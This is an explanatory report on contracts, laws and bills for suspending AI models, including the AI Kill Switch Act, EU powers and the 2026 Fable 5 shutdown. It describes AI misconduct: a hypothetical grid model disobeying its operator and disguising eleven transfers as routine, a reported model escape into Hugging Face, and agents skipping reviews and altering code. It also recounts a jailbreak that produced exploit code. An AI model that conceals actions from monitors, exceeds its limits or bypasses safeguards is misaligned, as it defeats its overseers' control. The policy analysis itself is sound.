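OpenAI has kept much more freedom for some products. Its *Service Terms* let it remove a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT built by a user, at any time, for any reason and without notice. A developer that wanted an unquestionable right to stop a service for safety reasons could put the same clause in its business contracts, though large customers would probably refuse to sign them.

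### How much a standard contract deters a stop

A standard contract probably does little to deter a safety stop. Credits are the only remedy for downtime under both cloud hosts' service-level agreements, though AWS's allows for exceptions in the customer agreement. Other clauses limit any wider claim. Anthropic excludes lost profits and the cost of buying a substitute, and caps its remaining liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. For the electricity company, the cap would be £480,000, and a gale that left 900,000 homes and businesses waiting twice as long for repairs could cost far more.

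OpenAI's cap is similar but has an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. A safety stop is always deliberate, so a customer might argue that the cap does not apply. That argument looks weak where the developer acted in good faith on real evidence, since misconduct means more than an intentional act. It would be stronger if the developer cited safety for a stop that was really caused by a shortage of computing capacity.

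OpenAI's prepaid customers bear a different cost. Scale Tier sells capacity in units, each tied to one fixed version of a model, and a unit of GPT-5.5 costs $750 a day. If OpenAI withdrew that version for three days for safety reasons, the customer would lose the use of $2,250 of prepaid capacity per unit. The services agreement makes fees non-refundable, with limited exceptions, so the customer would bear that loss unless the uptime promise produced a credit.

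The larger costs to a developer come from outside the contract. It loses usage revenue while the model is off, and customers may decide not to depend on it again. For example, NEPIC, an industry group in north-east England, published a legal article on its website, *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, after the US government's order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models. The article advised businesses to limit AI in critical processes, consider older models, and prepare to switch to another supplier. It also suggested British models, once good ones exist.

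This is advice, and it doesn't show how many customers followed it. But permanently losing 5% of its customers would cost a supplier more than a month's credits. A developer with 1,000 customers like the electricity company would earn £480 million a year from them, so losing 50 would cost it £24 million every year. A single 72-hour stop for all 1,000 would cost £4 million in lost sales and, if Google's table applied and nothing cancelled the credits, another £18 million in credits.

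The contract doesn't push a developer towards a shutdown either, because the clauses that limit what the developer owes for withdrawing a model also limit what it owes a customer for leaving a dangerous one running. Standard terms would therefore have little influence on the decision, and reputation, regulation and the views of whoever is on duty would matter more.

### Customers who bargain for a guarantee

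The largest customers can sometimes negotiate better terms than the standard ones. NEPIC's article advises businesses to negotiate remedies for suspensions, which moves some of the risk to the supplier. It says this is likely to be difficult for cheap, off-the-shelf services but possible in large outsourcing contracts. It also warns businesses not to promise their own customers more availability than they can obtain from their suppliers. For example, a software company that builds a hosted model into a hospital's records system may have promised the hospital 99.9% uptime without any uptime commitment from the model's developer.

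A negotiated clause can make stopping the model expensive or forbid it. If the parties delete the exclusion for suspensions, the developer can still stop the model but must pay the credit, a cost it can estimate in advance and perhaps insure against. If the developer instead promises never to suspend, the customer could ask a court to enforce the promise.

Anthropic's standard terms show how this might work. A dispute ordinarily goes through 45 days of informal discussion and then to arbitration, which would be too slow for an electricity company with a gale two days away. But the terms let either side seek equitable relief, which includes an urgent court order to do something or refrain from doing it. A customer on the standard terms has no promise of uninterrupted service to enforce. If the electricity company had negotiated one, its lawyers could ask a judge on Friday morning to order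 the developer to turn the model back on.

Other customers want to be able to stop the model themselves. In TechTarget's 2026 interview *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Nikki Bhargava of the law firm Reed Smith described companies that want kill-switch rights in their contracts with AI vendors. They worry that a vendor's system will behave badly inside their own systems, and that they can't unplug something that runs in another company's data centre. She also said that large companies don't always know when a vendor has turned on an AI function in software they already use.

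These demands are compatible with a guarantee of service. A hospital can reasonably want both a promise that the vendor will not cut it off and a switch to cut off the vendor. Together, the promise and the switch move the decision to cut off service from the developer to the customer. That suits faults the customer can see, but works much less well for faults the developer has found through its other customers or faults the model has concealed, as in the case of the electricity company.

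### Government customers

A US federal agency that accepts OpenAI's standard agreement could lose access on the same grounds as any other customer. The agreement classes the services as commercial computer software and gives federal bodies only the rights that all other customers have, except where the law prohibits this. It cites the federal procurement rules on commercial software, under which agencies ordinarily accept the licence a vendor offers to the public if it is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs.

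The condition about the government's needs gives an agency a reason to ask for better terms. Under OpenAI's agreement, these can go in the signed order form, which prevails over the general terms if the two conflict. An agency could use the form to delete or narrow the suspension clause, or to require the vendor to keep an older model available. Whether it succeeds depends on how much the vendor wants the business.

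Governments have good reasons to ask for guarantees of continued service. Anthropic and AWS may each end their standard contracts for any reason with 30 days' notice. Anthropic may also suspend a service that has become materially more expensive to provide, even if the service poses no danger. An army that had built its planning around a hosted model could lose it because of a rise in the price of computing, a disagreement over policy or a dispute between the vendor and one of its suppliers. Even without cutting off service, the vendor could use the possibility as leverage in negotiations.

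### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense

This concern reached the US courts in 2026, in litigation between Anthropic and the Department of Defense. The department argued that a vendor that can disable or alter a model is itself a risk. In reply, Anthropic addressed what it could technically do.

The department argues that the vendor's control is itself the danger, whatever the vendor intends. Military planners ordinarily ask what a supplier could do as well as what it is likely to do, and a commander can't suspend an operation while lawyers discuss a clause. But the same argument applies to nearly every supplier of hosted software. AWS, Google and OpenAI all reserve some right to withdraw or restrict a service. If that ability alone makes a vendor unacceptable, an agency would have to give up hosted models or run the models itself.

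Whether a vendor has that ability depends on where the model runs. A developer can cut off an agency that uses the developer's own service, but not one that has a copy on isolated computers. If a cloud company hosts the model, the developer may have to act through the host, and the host can also act alone. According to NEPIC's article, a model hosted in Britain is no safer from a foreign shutdown if its owner can still connect to the data centre and turn the model off.

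Altering a model is different from disabling it, and an uptime promise gives almost no protection against alteration. A model that has become more cautious, or worse at a certain task, still returns successful replies, so it counts as fully available under the service-level agreement. A customer that fears alteration needs a fixed version and the right to test any replacement before using it. Scale Tier partly meets this need because it is tied to one specific version of a model, although OpenAI still runs that version on its own service.

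Isolation protects an agency from its vendor but makes a safety stop harder. A developer that can't reach a copy of its model usually can't monitor that copy either. Suppose the developer learns from its commercial customers that a version disguises forbidden actions as routine ones. It could warn the army, but it could not withdraw the army's copy or check the army's logs for the same pattern. The army would have to find the problem, judge how serious it was and stop the model itself, possibly during an operation that depended on it.

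A ban on suspension would have a similar effect on a hosted model, except that the developer could see the dangerous behaviour and would have to either breach the contract or leave the model running. A hospital's model might keep giving wrong drug doses while the two companies' lawyers discussed whether the evidence was good enough.

The strongest argument on each side concerns a different reason for suspending a model. An army or a hospital needs protection against a vendor that withdraws a model over price, politics or a commercial dispute, and the vendor can give up those grounds without reducing safety. The vendor needs to be able to suspend a model on evidence that it is dangerous. A contract could therefore drop the right to suspend for cost or convenience, keep a right to suspend for a specified danger, and require the vendor to explain its evidence and offer an older model in the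 meantime.

Such a clause would still leave the hard question of who decides whether the danger is real. If the vendor decides alone, a vendor that objects to a military operation could describe its objection as a safety concern. If the customer must agree, the shutdown must wait for a customer that may badly want to keep the model running. An independent referee would take time to decide, and on a classified system might not be allowed to see the evidence.

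The parties could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on what counts as evidence. They could, for example, let the vendor restrict a model at once if its logs showed it evading a written limit, and require the vendor to consult first in other cases. Under that rule, the vendor could immediately restrict the electricity company's model, which made eleven disguised transfers, but would have to consult before restricting a new model over a vague worry that it was too capable.

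## Laws and bills that require or authorise stopping an AI system

Under suspension clauses, the companies that signed the contract decide whether to stop a model. Since 2024, legislators in the United States, Britain and the European Union have tried to limit the companies' control over that decision. Some of their laws and bills require a company to be able to stop its AI system, and others let an official order the company to stop it. The proposals aimed specifically at frontier models have mostly failed or are still bills, but EU law already contains several narrower powers.

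### California's "full shutdown"

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, which would have required a shutdown capability. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train and cost over $100 million, along with some modified versions of them.

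Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a prompt "full shutdown", which meant ending the training and operation of the model and every derivative the developer controlled. The duty would not have covered copies that other people had downloaded. The developer would also have had to write down the conditions under which it would carry out a shutdown. Owners of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off customers who were using enough computing power to train a covered model.

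No official could order a full shutdown. The Attorney General could sue a developer that broke the rules and ask for an injunction, but otherwise the developer decided whether to shut down.

The bill required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to take into account, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This was sensible but would have been hard to do in an emergency, because a developer that sells through a cloud host may not know which customers run infrastructure and would have little time to find out. The bill did not require the developer to warn those customers, offer them an older model or restore the service. Nor did it indicate how much disruption would justify leaving a dangerous model running.

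Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents but contains no shutdown duty.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to build

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill addresses the problems behind two recent incidents. In one, an OpenAI model escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, the Commerce Department "awkwardly" used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models.

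The bill before the US House of Representatives covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. It applies to a company that runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A cloud company that hosts another developer's model could meet that test. The northern electricity company would not meet it even if it were American, because it uses the model itself and does not offer it to others.

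The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and would have 90 days to write binding rules. The rules must require each covered company to be able to do four things:

- stop inference, which means stopping the model from processing requests
- end users' access to the model
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses a risk
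- shut the model down

The bill does not define shutting down, so it is unclear how that differs from stopping inference for everyone. Covered companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, whereas EU law and the British bill require a first notification within 24 hours.

When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider requiring graduated measures for when there is evidence of a credible risk. A company could slow the model down, restrict who uses it, disable one capability, suspend it or shut it down. It could also move an operation that depends on the model to "a backup system or an earlier version". The Secretary must also consider the risk of any such measure disrupting critical infrastructure.

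These two instructions are the most useful part of the bill for anyone who depends on a model, but they only require the Secretary to consider the measures. The Secretary could consider backups and still leave them out of the rules. A rule that included them would bind only covered companies, so it could require a developer to keep an older version ready but could not require a hospital to keep enough staff to work without either version.

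### The emergency order

The Secretary could order a company to act after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill defines four kinds of incident: sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a loss-of-control scenario in which the system pursues a goal that nobody intended.

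The shutdown power is broader than the bill's sponsors describe. They refer to systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but concealment and loss of control qualify without any harm. The northern electricity company's model would probably qualify on both grounds. It logged eleven disguised transfers as routine, which looks like concealment from a monitoring mechanism, and it disobeyed its operator in a critical-infrastructure setting, which the bill gives as an example of loss of control. The Secretary could order a shutdown on Thursday night, although the developer's report would not be due until two weeks after Saturday's gale.

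In another respect, the power is narrower than the sponsors suggest, because an order requires an incident that has already occurred, and a dangerous capability doesn't count as one. If officials believed a model was too good at hacking but no incident had occurred, the emergency clause would not apply. That is roughly how the sponsors describe the Anthropic case, so the Commerce Department might still have had to rely on the export law.

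It is also doubtful whether the Hugging Face case meets the definition, which excludes anything that happens in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) or other structured testing. OpenAI was testing its model at the time, so its lawyers could argue that the break-in did not count. They would probably be wrong, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and a model that has escaped is no longer in one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", which might not have the same limit.

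The ordered action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident" and may include any of the four required capabilities. The clause does not mention critical infrastructure, and the four capabilities do not include moving an operation to a backup. The words "may include" still allow the Secretary to order such a move.

The bill measures an order's proportionality against the incident and does not mention the order's consequences. Nothing in the emergency clause requires the Secretary to consider, for example, a hospital that would lose its records system. In practice, a sensible Secretary would probably think about hospitals and power lines, especially with advice from CISA, whose job includes protecting infrastructure.

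As soon as practicable after receiving an order, the company must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its operating data, notify operators and users where practicable of the order and how it might affect them, and then confirm that it has complied. The company need not give notice before the shutdown takes effect. The Secretary must check compliance through an audit, inspection or other forensic review, and report to Congress.

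The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and if the Secretary does not respond, the request is refused. The company could therefore wait up to a week after the order for an answer. It also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. The bill does not address whether the court could pause the order while considering the case.

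A company that violates the emergency clause faces a penalty of up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. A company that only just met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so the penalty could be nearly 15 times that revenue. The Secretary must consider good faith and hold a hearing before imposing a penalty. Even so, few companies would keep a model running in the hope of winning the dispute later.

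### What the bill leaves out

The bill has no procedure for restoring a model. It does not limit how long an order lasts, require the Secretary to review it, or specify what the company must prove to have it lifted. The company can contest the order only by filing the petition within the first 48 hours, before it has had much time to investigate, or by going to the appeals court within 60 days.

The bill provides no compensation for the company or its customers and no protection from lawsuits. The lack of protection from lawsuits probably matters little to a company that obeys an order, because American contract law generally excuses a party when a government order prevents it from performing, and large AI suppliers' standard terms usually allow them to suspend service for legal reasons.

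If a developer finds disguised transfers and withdraws the model at once, before any order arrives, any customer with a negotiated service guarantee could sue, and the developer would have no order to show the court. If it reports the incident and waits for an order, its legal position is safer, but the model stays on. A bill meant to speed up shutdowns would therefore give cautious lawyers a reason to recommend waiting.

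Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a rival bill in the Senate, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy advanced systems without taking part, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. It is much better suited to stopping a launch than to stopping a model that a hospital already uses, and it has no procedure for services that depend on a model. This bill and the Kill Switch Act will both lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in January 2027.

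### The British shutdown amendments

In Britain, MPs tried to add a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would also make large data centres essential services. Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the power in new clause 12 (NC12). Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that 11 MPs supported the clause and that the government had not endorsed it. The campaign group ControlAI, which also supports the American bill, backed the clause.

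*Alex Sobel's amendment* (UK Parliament, 2026) would let ministers write regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys. The power would exist only if ministers wrote the regulations.

The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had caused or contributed to a compromise of an important computer system, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. Such a risk must be reasonably likely to lead to large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. This threshold is much higher than the American bill's. Eleven disguised load transfers that interrupted nobody's supply would probably not meet it before the gale arrived.

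NC12 treats disruption to essential services only as a reason to order a shutdown. It does not require the Secretary of State to consider the disruption that the shutdown itself would cause. This is a serious gap because an order can cover a whole data centre, so other tenants would lose service too. The regulations would also have to set out an investigation process, including measures to prevent a recurrence, that the data centre must complete before it resumes operations. A hospital's records stored in the same building could stay offline until the AI investigation was over.

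NC12 is more careful than the American bill in other respects. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed to comply, provide secure communication channels and hold regular emergency exercises. The Secretary of State would have to report to Parliament on the shutdown within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. The High Court could order compensation.

NC12 gives a right to go to the High Court only over the enforcement powers, which the Secretary of State could use after suspecting that a data centre had committed an offence by ignoring the regulations. The right does not cover the original shutdown direction. A data centre could still challenge that direction through ordinary judicial review, but the clause's express reference to compensation would not apply.

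MPs debated NC12 on 16 June 2026 (UK Parliament transcript) but did not add it to the bill. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed a revised version in the Lords, supported by Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding of Winscombe. The revised version appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

His version covers any AI system available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services, even if the system doesn't run in a British data centre. Companies that deploy such systems would have the same duties to prepare as data centres, and breaking them could bring up to two years in prison. The High Court clause is drafted worse than in NC12 because the subsections have moved, and it now refers to the list of criminal penalties when it should refer to the enforcement powers.

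Clement-Jones also proposed a milder route to a safety stop, in which the government's AI Security Institute would set safety standards for certain frontier systems and could suspend or restrict a system that failed to meet them. It could use these powers only if the system's capabilities posed a material risk to the computer systems behind essential activities. Ministers would have to provide for notice, representations and appeals. The Institute would have to take into account that proportionate regulation is desirable. That might lead it to consider services that depend on the system, but the clause does not mention them.

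### The government's objections and its own clause

The government rejected the shutdown power. It argued that Britain cannot simply turn AI off and that blocking access to a model at home would not stop people building or misusing it elsewhere, according to *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, a TechRadar article by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot.

The second argument holds for a foreign criminal who uses a foreign model to attack a British hospital. It is weaker when the danger comes from the hospital's own use of the model, since cutting off British access would then remove the danger. Clement-Jones's definition of an emergency could cover either case.

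Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported on 7 September that peers were calling for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) describes the government's announcement on 12 October that it would look at strengthening the bill against AI risks and at ways to identify and report near misses.

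The government then tabled its own AI clause on 19 October. Commentators disagree about how much power it would give ministers. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that ministers would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those that refused.

According to Miller's *Cyber security*, the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked in the Commons for an example of what this would capture, the minister said he might have to write to the MP. Miller found the clause too weak, objecting that near misses would be reported voluntarily, if at all. His company, HelmGuard, found its own agents skipping reviews and changing colleagues' code.

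Both writers have a position to defend, since Smith worries about losing access to American models and Miller wants closer monitoring of agents. Both accounts can be true, because a power to investigate incidents can be broad and still apply only after an incident. Neither writer describes a power to switch a model off. As Miller describes it, the clause might not cover the electricity company's disguised transfers, because they had caused no incident.

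The government's closest equivalent to a shutdown power may be in a different set of amendments, which the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, had tabled by late August. They would let the Secretary of State direct a company that carries on an essential activity, or supplies a company that does, to stop using another company's products or services, or to remove, disable or modify them. The Secretary of State could do this only if they considered that the products or services could create a risk to national security and that the direction was necessary and proportionate.

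Such a direction would apply to the company that had to stop using the model, not to the developer, and the model would keep running for everyone else. The Secretary of State must consult that company and the vendor where reasonably practicable, unless this would harm national security. The direction must allow a reasonable period for any action it requires, and it can include measures to limit the effects on the essential activity. The northern electricity company could therefore use the consultation to explain that its engineers need most of Friday to check the load transfers.

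Even in an emergency, ministers must make regulations specifying which companies can receive directions before they can use these powers. Parliament must normally approve the regulations in advance. In urgent cases they can take effect immediately, but they lapse after 28 days without approval. The Secretary of State could forbid a company that receives a direction to disclose it, which could prevent a hospital from learning why its electricity supplier had changed its systems.

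Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has since called for an international agreement under which people can tell when AI "is going wrong and step in", according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. His government's bill would help ministers tell when something has gone wrong. From published accounts, their clearest way to step in is to order British companies to stop using a model.

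### The EU's stop button and recall power

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that a human overseer can interrupt them with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. A TechRadar article argued that the EU had rejected the idea of a red button, but it cited Article 55, which does not mention a button and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage risks and report serious incidents.

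This is the only instrument discussed here that requires a safe state. The developer of the electricity company's model would have to solve the problem of half-finished load transfers before selling the system. The adjoining Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans. In principle, the two duties complement each other, because a system with a tested backup is easier to stop.

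Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to suspend its use, and to inform the developer and the authorities without undue delay, if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The article makes no exception for essential services.

That could put a European electricity company in a difficult position before a gale. The company might point to the definition of risk, which refers to harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose, and argue that using a flawed model in a storm is more acceptable than having none. But the definition concerns the risks of the product, and it would be a strained reading to weigh them against the risks of doing without it.

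The rules on high-risk systems have not taken effect yet, and they may not cover the models that matter most to continuity. For infrastructure such as electricity and water supply, the Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component. Its preamble describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. This would include a model that shuts a valve when pressure rises too high, but might exclude one that a grid company cannot operate without. If such a model is excluded, the company would have no duty to suspend it and no guarantee of a stop button.

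The European Commission has a separate power over general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier models. Under Article 93, it may ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where necessary and appropriate. The Act defines "recall" of an AI system to include disabling it for organisations that already use it. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer, and it can make the developer's commitments binding.

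Although the Act calls this a request, a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU courts. An affected hospital could invoke the Commission's general duty to act proportionately, but Article 93 does not mention dependent services, notice or a replacement model. The Commission has had this power since August 2026. Unlike the American bill, it requires no past incident, but the dialogue and the threat of a later fine make it slower.

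### Whether a stop can be a serious incident

The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which it defines as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that directly or indirectly lead to a person's death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. It is unclear whether a safety stop could itself meet this definition.

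A deliberate stop is not a malfunction, because the system is doing what its overseer tells it to do. It might count as an "incident", which the Act doesn't define separately. The definition also covers indirect effects, which allows a simpler argument. If an operator stops a model because it malfunctioned, and people suffer harm because it is no longer running, the malfunction has arguably led to the harm.

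The disruption must also be "irreversible". A three-day power cut is serious, but it ends when engineers restore the supply. On an ordinary reading, a stop would cause irreversible disruption only if it did something lasting, such as damaging equipment that the company could not repair. Most safety stops would therefore fall outside this part of the definition, even if they interrupted the supply to 900,000 homes and businesses.

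Harm to people is a more likely route. Suppose the electricity company were in the EU and its model counted as high-risk. It disconnects the model on Thursday, the gale brings down a line on Saturday, and repairs take twice as long as usual. A man who relies on an electric breathing machine at home becomes seriously ill. The developer's lawyers would argue that the gale caused the harm and the slower repairs only failed to prevent it. Since the Act covers indirect causes, a regulator could reasonably disagree.

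Developers must report a serious incident within 15 days, within 10 days if someone has died, or within two days if infrastructure has been irreversibly disrupted. The duty to report doesn't make the stop unlawful, but it can delay repair and restoration, because the developer must inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could interfere with a later investigation of the causes.

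### Suspending a bank's technology supplier

The EU's most detailed attempt to reconcile stopping a system with continuity of service is in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a 2022 regulation on the computer systems of banks, insurers and other financial companies. Financial supervisors can designate a technology supplier as critical, then examine it and recommend changes. The supplier has 60 days to say whether it will follow the recommendations.

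If the risk remains, Article 42 lets a national supervisor require banks to suspend all or part of their use of the supplier's service until the supplier has dealt with the risk. The supervisor can also require banks to end their contracts with the supplier. It may take either step only as a last resort, after warning the banks and giving them time to respond, and the banks can appeal.

Before deciding on a suspension, the supervisor must consider whether it would put a bank's business continuity at risk despite the bank's efforts to avoid disruption. The supervisor must also consider how serious the supplier's failings are and how long they have lasted. A bank must then have enough time to adjust its contracts and use the exit plans that DORA already requires.

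This process would take months, which is too slow to stop a model that has begun moving customers' money without permission. It is better suited to a supplier that has ignored its supervisors for a year. The delay is meant to give a bank time to move to another supplier before the suspension begins. In an emergency, a supervisor would have to rely on its other powers or on the bank's judgement.

Article 42 applies to AI only when a designated supplier provides it. The first list of designated suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. None was a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. If a bank used an Anthropic model through AWS, it would be using a critical supplier's service, so a supervisor could in principle suspend that part of the service. Article 42 would not apply if the bank bought the same model directly from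 Anthropic.

### Montana's shutdown clause

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, which state senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced as SB 212, originally contained a clause combining a shutdown duty with a continuity duty. Anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure would have had to be able to disable the system and return to human control within a reasonable time. The bill's original title also mentioned shutdowns of AI-controlled critical infrastructure.

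The introduced text also required the operator to consider, as appropriate, the disruption that a full shutdown might cause. This requirement closely resembled the instruction in SB 1047, but it applied to the company that ran the infrastructure, which was far better placed to follow it. The operator also needed a risk management policy, reviewed and tested every year, with a fallback for keeping the facility running without AI.

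The enacted version kept only a reduced form of the policy. An operator must develop a reasonable policy after deploying the system, taking account of a recognised standard such as the risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan the operator has already prepared under federal requirements is enough. The enacted version dropped the duties to be able to disable the system, to consider disruption, and to test a fallback every year.

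A careful operator would probably include a shutdown procedure in its policy anyway, since the recognised standards deal with taking systems out of service. But a Montana power company with a reasonable policy could comply with the Act even if it had no practical way to disconnect its AI. It would also have no legal reason to keep its old software or train its staff to work without the model.

The rest of the Act makes government shutdowns harder. Any state restriction on the private use of computing for lawful purposes must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. One such interest under the Act is ensuring that AI-controlled infrastructure has a risk policy. A Montana official who ordered a company to switch off a model would have to meet that test, but a federal order under the AI Kill Switch Act would not.

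### Who can object on behalf of dependent services

Whether a hospital or power company has any say in a shutdown depends largely on who receives the order. The table shows who would have a formal say under each law or bill, and what it provides for services that rely on the system.

| Instrument | Who receives the duty or order | Who has a formal say | Provision for dependent services |
|---|---|---|---|
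| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developer | Nobody outside the developer | Developer considers disruption to infrastructure |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Developer or host | Developer or host, after the order | Notice where practicable; disruption considered when the rules are written |
| NC12 and the Lords version (not adopted) | Data centre; also AI companies in the Lords version | The same companies, mainly over enforcement | None, though a court could order compensation |
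| UK vendor directions (government amendments) | Company that uses the product | That company and the vendor, normally beforehand | Reasonable time to act; possible measures to limit the effects |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Operator | Operator makes the decision | None |
| AI Act, Article 93 | Developer | Developer, in dialogue or in court | None |
| DORA, Article 42 | Bank | Bank, beforehand and on appeal | Supervisor considers continuity and allows time to move |
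| Montana's Act | Operator | Operator makes the decision | A risk policy |

Orders addressed to the user of an AI system tend to come with consultation and time to prepare, because the user must comply. Orders addressed to the developer can stop a model for everyone at once, but the developer's customers have no part in the procedure. Under the American bill, the developer could ask the Secretary to reconsider and then go to court. A hospital that had lost its records system would have to persuade the developer to make its case, and the developer might not do so if it was embarrassed by its model or welcomed the order as an excuse for the shutdown.

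## What happened when AI services were interrupted in 2026

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its customers within hours. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls this the first time a government's intervention ended general access to a model. In September, OpenAI voluntarily paused work on its most capable models, apparently without any loss of service to its customers.

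### From release to shutdown in three days

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful help with hacking.

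Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a prompting method that gets around a model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and by Friday 12 June officials were pressing Anthropic to withdraw the model.

The table gives the events of that Friday in US Eastern and British time. An Anthropic source described the phone call to Axios, which reported it in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The time of the order comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The last two entries come from Willison (2026), a software developer whose script sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute until it stopped responding.

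| Eastern time | British time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 pm | 6:00 pm | Officials phone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 2:30 pm | 7:30 pm | The deadline passes and the models stay on |
| 5:21 pm | 10:21 pm | Anthropic receives the export-control directive |
| 9:01 pm | 2:01 am, Saturday | Anthropic's statement is public, but Willison can still use Fable 5 |
| 9:59 pm | 2:59 am, Saturday | Willison's request fails |

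Anthropic therefore cut Willison off 4 hours and 38 minutes after it received the directive, and about nine hours after the phone call. Other users may have lost access a little earlier or later. Anthropic had kept the models available for more than four hours after it was asked to withdraw them voluntarily, but it withdrew them within five hours of the order, which threatened criminal penalties.

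### Why an order about foreign nationals cut off everyone

The directive was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Fortune (2026) reports that it required Anthropic to get government approval before offering either model to any user abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. It did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans in the United States. Export law treats giving a foreign national access to a controlled technology inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The law firm Steptoe explains that this "deemed export" rule is why nationality led to the shutdown.

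The order took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees as well as foreign users. Anthropic might have been able to block foreign internet addresses quickly, but that would not have been enough, because it could not reliably check a user's nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for everyone and left all its other models running, including Claude Opus 4.8.

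Lutnick's legal authority was doubtful. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which carries a Reuters report on the letter, says he relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export-control expert said the department had never used that power before. Others pointed out that customers use AI models remotely, and that the export regulations do not control remote use. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so no court had to decide whether he had the authority.

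The choice of law made the shutdown wider than the danger required. Officials were worried about one hacking technique. A safety order could have required Anthropic to block that capability and leave the rest of the model running, but an export control can only regulate who receives a technology.

### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

The letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. In public, officials talked mostly about the jailbreak. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Fortune reports that Sacks described the export control as a reluctant step. These accounts leave it unclear how much time Anthropic had to fix the problem, since its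 source said officials gave it no details of the threat.

In a statement, Anthropic objected that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. It also argued that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt all new releases. Anthropic said it supported a government power to block unsafe deployments if Congress set out a fair and transparent process for using it.

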